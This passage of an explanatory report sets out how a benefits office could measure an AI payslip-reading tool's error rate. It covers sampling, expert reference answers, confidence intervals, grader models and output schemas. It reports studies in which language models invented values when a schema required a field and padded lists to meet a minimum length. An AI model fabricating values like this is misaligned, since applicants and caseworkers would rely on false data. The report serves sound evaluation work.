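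### Drawing the cases

The test set should be a random sample of real cases. Caseworkers may pick memorable cases, and the vendor has an interest in picking cases with clean documents. In a simple random sample, every case in the period has the same chance of selection, so the share of errors in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the whole caseload.

This holds only if the office draws from a complete list. GAO found that staff conducting VBA's accuracy reviews had dropped about 10% of the 14,286 claims first selected in 2013 because the claims had moved between regional offices. In the previous year, claims that VBA redistributed between offices had been less accurate than the rest, at 82.6% compared with 86.5%. With that difference, leaving out a tenth of the caseload raises the reported accuracy by only 0.4 points. Omissions could distort a payslip tool's measured accuracy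 much more. Suppose the blurriest 5% of the invented county's uploads have an error rate of 20% and account for a third of all its errors. If staff discard them as unreadable, the measured error rate falls from 3% to 2.1%, but the applicants who sent them still need a decision.

The sample should also cover several months. On the first payslip of the year, pay for the period and pay for the year to date are the same, so a tool that confuses the two columns would make no visible error.

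A random sample contains few of the cases an office worries about most. Of the county's 400 test cases, about 80 would be recommended denials, and about six of those would be wrong, which is too few for a precise estimate. The remedy is stratified sampling, in which staff divide the cases into groups and draw a chosen number at random from each.

The county could run the tool on a month of past cases, then draw 200 recommended denials and 200 recommended grants. It would expect about 15 errors among the denials and four among the grants. To estimate the overall error rate, it must weight each group's rate by that group's share of the caseload: 0.2 × 7.5% + 0.8 × 1.9% = 3%. Pooling the two groups would give 19 errors in 400, or 4.8%, which is too high because denials make up half the sample but only a fifth of the caseload.

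VBA did not use this weighting. It drew about 21 claims a month from each of 57 offices, large or small, and averaged the results. GAO found that weighting would have lowered the national rate only from 89.5% to 89.1%, but would have lowered one office's rate by 3.6 points. The Los Angeles office would have dropped from 46th place to 56th. GAO also calculated that VBA could review over 5,000 fewer claims a year without losing the precision it wanted. That would free about 1,000 staff days for other work, such as checking the types of claim that most often go wrong.

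Some types of case are so rare that even a large random sample may contain none. Suppose one application in 200 involves a parent and child who share a name and address, so the tool may credit one with the other's pay. A sample of 400 would contain two such cases on average, but would have a 13% chance of containing none. The county should pull these cases from several months of records and report their error rate separately. If there are still too few, staff can write artificial ones. Staff can use these to show that a fault exists, but not to estimate how often it occurs.

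Hand-picked documents have the same limit. *ExtractBench* uses 35 documents chosen to expose particular weaknesses, such as trouble with very long lists or hundreds of fields. This is a sensible way to find where models fail, but an office could not use the resulting score to predict its own error rate, even if its documents were similar.

Finally, the office has to keep the test cases away from whoever writes the prompt. If an engineer sees the 12 wrong recommendations in the county's sample and adds an instruction to fix each one, a second run on the same 400 cases might show no errors, although the tool may be hardly better on new cases. The office should therefore split its cases at random before work begins, into one set for improving the prompt and another that stays locked until the final test. Vals AI similarly uses its SNAP test questions only for published tests. All of an applicant's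 payslips should go into the same set, because this month's payslip looks almost exactly like last month's. If the tool fails the final test and is corrected, the office needs new cases to test it again.

### Settling the reference answers

A reference answer is the answer that qualified people have agreed is correct for a test case. The county needs one for each field and one for the recommendation, each with a note of the payslip line and the rule that support it. Ponak's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* describes a small pilot test that worked this way. Experts validated the answers to its 30 questions about SNAP, and the developers traced those answers line by line to federal regulations and to federal and state guidance.

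Experts also make mistakes, and these distort the measured error rate. Suppose the tool is wrong in 3% of cases and the reference answers are wrong in 2%, independently of each other. With only two possible recommendations, the tool and the reference disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 0.03 × 0.98 + 0.97 × 0.02 = 4.9% of cases. The measured error rate is then more than 60% higher than the true rate. If reviewers can see the tool's output while they work, the measured rate may instead be too low, because they may accept the tool's mistakes as correct.

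The VA's accuracy rates come from a program of this kind, in which reviewers use a checklist to examine a sample of finished claims. VA OIG's *The Systematic Technical Accuracy Review Program* concluded that the program had not adequately identified deficiencies in claims processing. When reviewers miss errors, the published accuracy rate is too high.

Double marking reduces the risk. Two caseworkers decide each case without seeing the tool's output or each other's answer, and a third person reviews the cases on which they disagree. SNAP uses a related method to check for payment errors. States review about 50,000 case files a year, and the federal department reviews about half of them again, according to FOX 5 NY's *USDA*.

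The office should report how often the two markers agreed, corrected for chance. If each marker called 80% of cases eligible at random, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this chance agreement with the formula (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the county's markers agree on 96% of cases, kappa is (0.96 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.88.

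How to resolve a disagreement depends on its cause. If one marker overlooked a line on the payslip, the third person corrects the answer. If the rule is unclear, more marking will not help. For example, one marker may count a one-off bonus in full while the other spreads it over the year. The official responsible for the policy has to decide how to count the bonus, put the decision in writing and have staff re-mark every case with a bonus. The engineer can then add the clarified rule to the prompt.

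Some rules deliberately leave room for judgement, so two competent caseworkers can reach different results. The county can then accept either recommendation as correct, or make "refer to a caseworker" the reference answer. Either way, the county should keep these cases in the test set, and the office should publish how many there are. They are likely to be among the hardest, and removing them would make the tool look better than it is.

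VBA once tested agreement by having staff from many offices decide the same claim from the full file. Each person needed about four hours, so VBA later relied mainly on short multiple-choice questionnaires, which about 3,000 employees could take. GAO found that VBA had not pretested the questionnaires to check that the questions were clear and the expected answers valid. The county can avoid the same mistake by having its markers work through 20 or 30 practice cases first and rewriting any instruction they interpret differently.

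### A scoring rule for each field

With the reference answers settled, someone still has to decide when an extracted value matches. Requiring identical text would penalise a tool for writing "Acme Inc" where the reference has "Acme Incorporated". A looser rule that suits names can be dangerous for amounts. *ExtractBench* solves this by writing a scoring rule for each field into the schema itself. An identifier has to match exactly, an amount may differ by a small margin, and another language model judges whether two pieces of free text mean the same. The invented county could adopt rules like these:

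| Field | Counts as correct |
|---|---|
| Employee | Same person, ignoring capitals and middle initials |
| Employer | Same organisation, ignoring endings such as "Inc" |
| Payment date | Same calendar date, in any format |
| Pay frequency | Exactly the right item from a fixed list |
| Gross pay | Same amount to the cent |
| Year-to-date gross pay | Same amount to the cent, or explicitly empty if the payslip does not show it |

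The choice of rule can determine whether a test catches a harmful error. One of *ExtractBench*'s rules, meant for text that may contain typing errors, measures how many characters differ and accepts a similarity of 0.8 or more. The strings "1,150.00" and "1,750.00" differ in one character out of eight, a similarity of 0.875. If the county applied that rule to gross pay, it would mark as correct the misreading that led it to deny the applicant the benefit. *ExtractBench*'s usual margin for amounts, 0.1%, is much safer, but an error within that margin could still change the result for an applicant within $2.50 of the income limit. Payslips print exact amounts, so the county has no reason to allow any margin.

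Empty fields need their own scoring rule. *ExtractBench* distinguishes a field that contains a value, a field the model has explicitly marked as empty (null) and a field that is missing from the output. If the reference answer has a value and the output lacks the field, the error is an omission. If the reference answer is explicitly empty and the output has a value, the error is a hallucination. For the payslip whose photograph cuts off the total for the year, the reference answer is "explicitly empty", so an output of $14,950 counts as a hallucination and an explicit "empty" counts as correct. If the scoring software skipped fields with a blank reference answer, it would never detect the invented total. The county should also count "empty" as an omission when the payslip does show the value.

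Output that the software cannot read must also stay in the calculation. *ExtractBench* counts none of its fields as correct but keeps them all in the total. Dropping such cases would leave mostly easier documents and raise the score.

The time needed to prepare reference answers depends more on the number of fields than on the number of pages. *ExtractBench* required 67.9 hours of expert work for its 35 documents. Seven company filings with 369 fields took 56.1 of those hours, about eight hours each. Ten credit agreements averaging 137 pages took about 17 minutes each, because the experts had to find only 13 fields. If a payslip with ten fields and a recommendation takes 15 minutes, double marking 400 cases would take the county 200 hours, plus the time to resolve disagreements.

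## Estimating the error rate from a sample

The county's 400 test cases now have reference answers, and 12 of the tool's recommendations disagree with them, a sample error rate of 3.0%. The office wants to know the rate across all 10,000 cases a month, but a different sample of 400 would probably have given a different count. If the true rate is 3%, about 96% of random samples this size contain between 6 and 19 errors, which correspond to measured rates of 1.5% to 4.75%.

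### The range behind 12 errors

A confidence interval is the range of true error rates that are reasonably compatible with a test result. To find the lower end, staff look for a rate so low that 12 or more errors would turn up in only 2.5% of samples. The upper end is a rate so high that 12 or fewer errors would turn up in only 2.5% of samples. In symbols, the upper end is the value of *p* that solves

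Σ C(400, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(400 − *j*) = 0.025, summed from *j* = 0 to 12,

where C(400, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases out of 400. Statistical software gives an interval of about 1.6% to 5.2%, or 160 to 520 wrong recommendations a month. If the office repeated the whole exercise many times with new samples, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Many reports instead use a shortcut, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ *n*). For the county this gives 1.3% to 4.7%, and the upper limit is too low. The shortcut gets less accurate as errors get rarer. If the sample contains no errors, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the tool is certain to have an error rate of zero.

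Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases. If staff marked 1,600 cases and found 48 errors, the interval would be 2.2% to 4.0%. The interval covers only chance variation from sampling, and does not account for wrong reference answers, discarded uploads or a change in the caseload after the test.

When deciding whether to release the tool, the office mainly needs to know how high the error rate could be. It can calculate a one-sided upper confidence bound, which is the highest error rate still compatible with the sample result at a stated confidence. At 95% confidence, the whole 5% risk of being wrong is the risk that the true error rate is above the bound. For 12 errors in 400, the bound is 4.8%, so the county can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, but not that it is below 4%.

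The interval is much wider for smaller groups. Suppose the sample divides exactly as the caseload does, with six errors among the 320 eligible applicants and six among the 80 ineligible ones. Suppose also that 40 of the 400 applicants are paid weekly, and the tool got one of those 40 wrong.

| Group in the sample | Cases | Errors | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 1.6% to 5.2% |
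| Eligible applicants | 320 | 6 | 1.9% | 0.7% to 4.0% |
| Ineligible applicants | 80 | 6 | 7.5% | 2.8% to 15.6% |
| Applicants with weekly pay | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 0.1% to 13.2% |

The county had set a limit of 50 wrongful denials among its 8,000 eligible applicants, or 0.625%. The lower end of the interval for that group is 0.69%, so the sample shows that the tool exceeds the limit. The limit for wrongful grants is 7.5%, and the sample can't show whether the tool meets it, because the true rate could be well under the limit or twice as high. The error rate for weekly pay could be anywhere from almost zero to one in eight.

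If staff calculate 95% intervals for 20 groups, about one interval may miss the true rate by chance. So a surprising result in one group is a good reason to draw more cases from it before changing the tool.

### Tests that find no errors

Suppose engineers correct the tool, and the new version gets every one of 400 new cases right. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance that one random case comes out right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* cases all come out right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

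(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 400 cases the bound is 0.75%, so a tool that gets all of them right could still make 75 wrong recommendations a month. The bound is close to 3/*n* for any large sample because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

An office can also calculate how many cases it has to mark to support a given limit. The last column assumes that two caseworkers each spend 15 minutes on every case.

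| Error limit | Cases needed, with no errors | Share of the county's caseload | Marking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | About one day | 150 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 (about 3,000) | About nine days | 1,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 (about 300,000) | 30 months | 150,000 hours |

The test in the last row would require about 75 years of full-time work. No county could run it before release, so anyone who promises an error rate of one in 100,000 needs another kind of evidence.

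A test that allows no errors also rejects many good tools. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of handling 299 cases without an error. The county can allow a few errors if it marks more cases. One error in 473 supports the same 1% limit, and so do two errors in 628. The 0.5% tool has a 39% chance of passing the two-error test, so it would still fail more often than not.

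The office has to choose the number of cases and the number of allowed errors before testing starts. If engineers could draw 299 new cases after each failure, a tool with an error rate of exactly 1% would have a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, compared with 5% in a single attempt.

### Accuracy on the test and accuracy on the caseload

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that evaluators use to compare models. Its score can describe a model's accuracy on exactly those questions or estimate its accuracy on all the similar questions that evaluators could have asked. Published results often leave unclear which is meant. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published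 as AI 800-3.

If the tool always gives the same answer for the same payslip, its error rate on the county's 400 sampled cases is exactly 3.0%. The county also needs correct decisions in the month's other 9,600 cases, and the interval of 1.6% to 5.2% estimates the error rate for those.

Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy therefore need different intervals. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the results by √*n*. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, this formula suits generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ clearly on a fixed set of questions even when the evidence that one is better in general is weak. If an agency chooses between two tools based on a small difference in benchmark scores, that difference could be due to luck in which questions were chosen.

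Generalized accuracy also depends on which questions count as "similar." The county's random sample represents its own caseload. The questions in a public benchmark are usually picked or invented, like the documents in *ExtractBench*, so evaluators can only assume what wider set they represent.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression used here to estimate each question's difficulty and each language model's capability. The method usually gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions. A county testing one tool on 400 cases has little need for this method, but it can learn from the difficulty estimates. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the difficulty assigned by the question writers was only weakly related to the difficulty for the models.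 Caseworkers' sense of which payslips are hard may be an equally poor guide to where the tool fails.

### Running each case several times

A language model can give different answers to the same input. Software often picks the next token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, but the output can still vary. The server groups requests differently as its load changes, which can alter the rounding in the calculations and occasionally change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first.

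Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the effect on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a customer database. The researchers ran every task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model supported it. They calculated outcome consistency by averaging (2*p̂* − 1)² across tasks, where *p̂* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three out of five scores 0.04.

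Outcome consistency was low for all the models. It did not reliably improve in newer ones, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. A payslip tool that reads one document and fills in a form has fewer steps where it can make a mistake, so these scores do not apply to it. The finding that accuracy and consistency can diverge is still a good reason to measure both. For example, a tool that misreads the same payslip in the same way every time is perfectly consistent but inaccurate.

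In the invented county, two tools have the same 3% error rate on 400 cases. Tool A gets the same 12 cases wrong on every run, while tool B has a 3% chance of getting any given case wrong on each run. A single run of each tool would not reveal this difference. After five runs, each tool has made about 60 errors in 2,000 attempts, but tool A's all fall on the original 12 cases and tool B's are spread over about 57. An engineer can study the 12 payslips that tool A gets wrong and look for a shared cause. Tool B has no fixed set of failures to study, and an applicant it wrongly refuses might have been approved a minute later.

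Repeated runs cannot replace additional cases, however. Let *pᵢ* be the chance of an error when the tool processes case *i*. With *n* cases and *K* runs of each, the variance of the measured error rate is

(*B* + *W*/*K*) ÷ *n*,

where *B* is the variance of *pᵢ* between cases and *W* is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), the variation within cases. More runs shrink only *W*. For tool A, *W* is zero, and the interval stays at 1.6% to 5.2% however often staff repeat the test. For tool B, *B* is zero, and the 2,000 attempts really do count as 2,000 observations, with an interval of 2.3% to 3.8%. Treating 2,000 attempts as 2,000 cases would badly overstate how much the county knows about tool A.

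In NIST's analysis of real benchmarks, models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about small tables of data and one about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table questions, models tended to answer each question consistently, but their accuracy varied more from one question to the next. On the logic questions, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question.

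Small changes to the input can matter as much as repetition. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. They arranged 544 questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated runs and all the variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

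These rates would overstate how often a model fails on ordinary work, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong in four tries. The pattern of errors still matters to a county that accepts photographs, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

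Rabanser and colleagues also found that some models' success depended on how the researchers phrased the instructions, even when the meaning stayed the same. An engineer who tidies the wording of the county's prompt may therefore change the error rate. Testing five rewordings before release would show how sensitive the tool is to phrasing.

Official guidance on repetition is still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented a draft of voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March 2026. The draft lists the number of trials per question as one of the settings that evaluators choose. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objected that the draft mainly treats this choice as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The cost argument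 is weak for the county because the expensive part of the test is preparing 400 reference answers, which staff can reuse for every run.

If the live tool processes each case once, the error rate to publish is the average over single runs. If staff instead counted a case as correct whenever any of five runs got it right, the result would not be the error rate that applicants face.

### Marking answers with a grader model

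The county does not need a grader model to score its 400 recommendations, because a simple program can check each "eligible" or "ineligible" against the reference answer. A grader is more useful when the output is free text, such as a letter explaining a refusal, or when an office wants to test thousands of cases that have no reference answers. But the grader also makes mistakes, so the share of answers it marks wrong can be far from the true error rate.

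Two numbers describe the accuracy of a grader that marks each answer correct or wrong. Sensitivity, *q₁*, is the share of correct answers it marks correct. Specificity, *q₀*, is the share of wrong answers it marks wrong. Suppose the county gives a grader with *q₁* = 0.95 and *q₀* = 0.80 the payslips, the eligibility rule and the tool's recommendations for a month of 10,000 cases.

| | Grader marks "correct" | Grader marks "wrong" | Total |
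|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is correct | 9,215 | 485 | 9,700 |
| Recommendation is wrong | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 9,275 | 725 | 10,000 |

The tool appears to have an error rate of 7.25%, more than twice the true 3%. Two-thirds of the recommendations that the grader marks wrong are correct. The grader rejects 5% of correct recommendations, and correct recommendations are so common that these false alarms outnumber the real errors.

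If the office knows *q₁* and *q₀*, it can undo the distortion. Let θ be the tool's true accuracy and *p* the share of answers that the grader marks correct. That share consists of correct answers that the grader accepts and wrong answers that it also accepts:

*p* = θ*q₁* + (1 − θ)(1 − *q₀*).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q₀* − 1) ÷ (*q₀* + *q₁* − 1).

With the county's numbers, θ = (0.9275 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.7275 ÷ 0.75 = 0.97, which recovers the 3% error rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to grader models and adds a confidence interval that allows for errors in the estimates of *q₁* and *q₀*.

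Without correction, a grader can make a tool look better as well as worse. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when θ = (1 − *q₀*) ÷ (2 − *q₀* − *q₁*), which is 80% for this grader. A tool with a true accuracy of 60% would appear to be 65% accurate, because the grader would pass many of its wrong answers. The grader also makes the differences between tools look smaller. If the county's error rate doubled from 3% to 6%, the apparent rate would rise only from 7.25% to 9.5%.

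Developers often report a single figure for how often a grader agrees with experts, as Vals AI did with its 80.6%. That figure can't be used in the formula because it combines *q₁* and *q₀*. It can also be high for a useless grader. A grader that marked every recommendation "correct" would agree with the county's staff 97% of the time but never find an error.

### When the correction fails

An office has to estimate *q₁* and *q₀* from cases that people have marked, and at low error rates a small mistake in *q₁* can make the tool look much better or worse than it is. Suppose the tool's true error rate is 3% and staff believe that the grader accepts 95% of correct recommendations. If the grader actually accepts 97% of them, it marks 94.69% of all recommendations correct, and the formula gives an error rate of 0.4%. If it actually accepts 93%, the formula gives 5.6%.

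This raises the question of whether people should simply mark the test cases themselves. Lee and colleagues work out when a grader helps, comparing two uses of the same number of human marks. The office can use them to measure the tool's errors directly, or to estimate *q₁* and *q₀* and then let the grader mark an unlimited number of cases. In very large samples, the grader gives the more precise answer only if

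θ(1 − θ) ≥ [(1 − θ)*q₀*(1 − *q₀*) + θ*q₁*(1 − *q₁*)] ÷ (*q₀* + *q₁* − 1)².

For the county, the left side is 0.029 and the right side is 0.090, so human marking is clearly better. With 400 human marks, the direct estimate has a margin of about ±1.7 percentage points, while the corrected grader estimate has a margin of about ±2.9, even if the grader marks millions of cases. The county would need about 1,240 human marks to make the corrected grader estimate as precise as the direct estimate from 400. At a 3% error rate, a grader that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers helps only if it is right more than 97.3% of the time on both, which is about as accurate as the tool it is marking.

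In published experiments, whether a model grader was good enough to beat human marking alone depended on the task. Lee and colleagues tried seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a collection of user votes on which of two models gave the better answer. None was good enough, though stronger graders such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. In the Chatbot Arena tests with GPT-4.1-mini as grader, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which can be too wide to be useful for a decision.

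*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines a more dangerous failure, in which evaluators estimate *q₁* and *q₀* on one model's answers and reuse them for another's. Reusing the estimates is safe only if the grader is equally good at judging both models, though an office that upgrades its model often may be tempted to do it to avoid estimating them again.

Fiedler tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions that had known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but it scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen 2.5 on the raw marks from the grader, Mistral Large. The correction with shared values of *q₁* and *q₀* widened this gap to 33 points. Its 95% interval of 19 to 49 points would have led readers to conclude with confidence that Qwen 2.5 was the more accurate model.

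This happened because the grader could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler measures this ability with *J* = *q₀* + *q₁* − 1, the denominator of the correction. *J* is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that marks at random. It was only 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error in the numerator. When Fiedler estimated *q₀* and *q₁* separately for each model, the false confidence disappeared, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

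Checking *J* first catches the worst cases, though not all of them. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equal, and the values of *J* were moderate and not clearly different. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded a tie. Fiedler therefore recommends publishing *q₁*, *q₀* and *J* with their intervals, and also the difference in *J* when an evaluation compares models. The county should also mark new cases by hand after each upgrade, because its old estimates of the grader may no longer hold.

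Another method, prediction-powered inference, works better with a weak grader. It takes the error rate people found in their sample and adjusts it according to whether the grader's marks are better or worse on that sample than on the whole caseload. The version Fiedler tested, PPI++, gives the adjustment less weight when the grader is poor, so at worst the office gets roughly the error rate people found. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma 3 ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true difference.

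For the county's grader, the best weight would be about 0.32. With that weight, the 400 human marks plus an unlimited number of grader marks would give an estimate as precise as about 530 human marks alone. This would save about 65 hours of double marking, far less than the thousands of extra marked cases might suggest. Lee and colleagues point out that the method becomes biased if the tool's accuracy differs between the human-marked cases and the rest. The county can avoid this by drawing both sets of cases at random from the same months.

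### A pass-or-fail test with a small human-marked set

An office deciding whether to release a tool needs to know whether its error rate is below the office's limit, but may not need the exact rate. It can use a test that has only a small risk of approving a tool whose rate is above the limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a test from a small set of human-marked cases and a large set that only the grader has marked.

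Suppose the county wants to establish that fewer than 5% of recommendations are wrong. The test has four steps:

1. Staff and the grader both mark the 400 sample cases, and staff use the results to estimate *q₁* and *q₀*. Suppose these come out at 0.95 and 0.80.
2. Staff translate the limit into the rate that this grader would report. A tool with a 5% error rate would appear to have (1 − *q₁*) + (*q₀* + *q₁* − 1) × 5% = 8.75%.
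3. They lower that figure to allow for chance in the grader-marked cases and in the estimates of *q₁* and *q₀*. With 10,000 grader-marked cases, the threshold for a 5% risk of wrongly approving the tool is 6.7%.
4. The tool passes if the grader marks fewer than 6.7% of its recommendations wrong.

The county's tool has an apparent error rate of 7.25%, so it fails, although its true rate of 3% is well under the limit. In the direct test, twelve errors in the 400 human-marked cases give an upper bound of 4.8%, which is just low enough to pass. The county would have reached the right result if it had ignored the grader instead of using it to mark 10,000 more cases.

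Most of the loss comes from having to estimate the grader's accuracy. If the county knew *q₁* and *q₀* exactly, the threshold would be 8.3% and the tool would pass easily. The tool would also pass with a better grader. With *q₁* = 0.99 and *q₀* = 0.95, the threshold would be 4.7% and the tool's apparent error rate 3.8%. Feng and colleagues give a formula for checking in advance whether a grader is good enough to beat the direct test. The better grader meets this requirement comfortably, while the original falls far short. In their experiments on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the grader-based test did better than direct testing when the grader was strong, and tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did better still.

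The method works less well for rare errors, which a benefits office most wants to rule out. The 400 human-marked cases contain only 12 wrong recommendations from which to estimate *q₀*. If the tool's error rate were 1%, there would be about four, and Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations become unreliable with so few. Adding more grader-marked cases doesn't help, because they don't show how the grader treats wrong answers. The county would have to find more real errors and have people confirm them.

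Staff also have to choose the grader and write its instructions using cases other than the 400 in the sample. If they try ten graders on those 400 cases and keep the one that agrees best, some of that agreement will be luck, and the risk of approving a bad tool will be higher than 5%.

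## Making the output fit a schema

Once the county can measure its tool's errors, it can start to reduce them. Broken structure is the easiest kind to remove, because a program can check the form of an output without reading the payslip. Engineers specify that form in a schema, and how they write the schema also affects how often the model invents a value.

### A schema for the payslip record

JSON Schema is a public standard for stating which fields an output must have and what each one may contain. A shortened schema for the invented county, with five of the ten fields, could look like this:

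```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "required": ["employer", "payment_date", "pay_frequency",
               "gross_pay", "gross_pay_year_to_date"],
  "properties": {
    "employer": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
    "payment_date": {"type": ["string", "null"],
                     "pattern": "^\\d{4}-\\d{2}-\\d{2}$"},
    "pay_frequency": {"enum": ["weekly", "every two weeks",
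                      "twice a month", "monthly", "not stated"]},
    "gross_pay": {"type": ["number", "null"]},
    "gross_pay_year_to_date": {"type": ["number", "null"]}
  }
}
```

Each entry under "properties" names a field and limits its value. Gross pay must be a number, so the text "about $1,150" is invalid. The pattern for the payment date requires year, then month, then day, which rules out 03/04/2026 because it could mean 3 April or 4 March. Pay frequency must come from a fixed list of values, called an enum. The "required" list names the fields that must appear, and "additionalProperties": false forbids any field not listed under "properties".

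Every field can also record that the payslip does not show the value. Pay frequency has the option "not stated", and the other fields accept null, JSON's marker for an empty value. A required field can still be null. If the model could leave out a field, such as the total for the year, staff could not tell whether the payslip lacked the value or the model had skipped it.

The recommendation needs a similar option. If the schema permits only "eligible" and "ineligible", the model has to choose one even when a payslip is unreadable, so the county should add "refer to a caseworker".

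### Why a forced value invites invention

Suppose an engineer defines the year-to-date field as a number and does not allow null. When the photograph of the payslip cuts off that total, every output that fits the schema will contain an invented figure, because the correct answer, null, is not allowed.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured what models do when asked for information that their input doesn't contain. One set of inputs was 40 social media posts that showed the number of likes and replies but not the replies. The study asked thirteen models to describe how people were reacting, which nobody could know from those posts. Each model received the question in three formats: free prose, a JSON schema with required fields, and a schema that also accepted "insufficient evidence" or null.

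GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 attempts when it answered in prose, in none when the schema included an option not to answer, and in all 40 when the schema had no such option. All nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also invented an answer every time the fields were required. When the schema included the option not to answer, eight of them still invented answers in at least 92% of attempts, and the ninth did in 60%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required form and explained why in prose, which was accurate but unusable for the receiving software. When it had the option not to answer, it filled in the form and invented answers in 58% of attempts.

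Prompt instructions did not reliably help. Usman told six models not to infer people's feelings, but when fields were required, the instruction made no difference to four of them, including GPT-5.5.

The type of field mattered too. The second set of inputs was 20 support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 picked a mood for the customer from the fixed list all 20 times, but in the free-text field for a quotation, it wrote that no quote was available. A number field or a fixed list has no room for such a note. The county calculates monthly income from two such fields, gross pay (a number) and pay frequency (a fixed list).

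A model is more likely to guess when describing a crowd's mood than when copying a printed total, so the county should not expect its tool to invent every missing value. It should include payslips with missing values in its test set and count how often its own model returns null for those values.

A minimum list length can have the same effect. Suppose the county's schema requires at least two payslips, to cover a month of two-week pay periods, and an applicant uploads only one. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 558 real documents, such as emails and receipts. When a document held fewer items than the minimum, stating the minimum in the schema raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5% to 55.4%. When software also prevented the model from returning a shorter list, the share was 90.1%. Permitting "N/A" as an entry lowered it only to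 51.0%.

Most of the extra entries were real text from the document. When a model was asked for at least three requests from an email that contained one, it listed the request, an unrelated sentence and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". About half of the extra entries would pass a check that they appear in the source. The county should therefore leave the minimum out of the schema and have a program count the payslips.

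Telling the models that fewer entries were acceptable removed the padding effect on average, but the models then missed 24.3% of the real items, compared with 17.0% when the prompt gave no number. Barali and Paudel did not test closed models, which may pad less.

### Asking, retrying and constraining

Engineers have three ways to make an output fit a schema, and they can combine them.

| Method | How it works | If the output does not fit |
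|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | The prompt contains the schema and an instruction to follow it | The case software rejects the output |
| Validating and retrying | A program checks the finished output and returns any error message to the model | The model tries again |
| Constrained decoding | Software blocks every token that would break the schema | This happens only if generation stops early or the software does not support part of the schema |

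For short forms, putting the schema in the prompt is often enough. *The Structured Output Benchmark* did this, and the median model's output fit the schema for 97.5% of the text questions. At that rate, the county would have 250 unusable outputs a month.

Format failures tend to recur. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) reran small models at several temperatures and found that their failures were stable from run to run. One retry may therefore fix fewer failures than it would if every attempt had an independent 2.5% chance of failure, in which case it would cut the 250 to about six.

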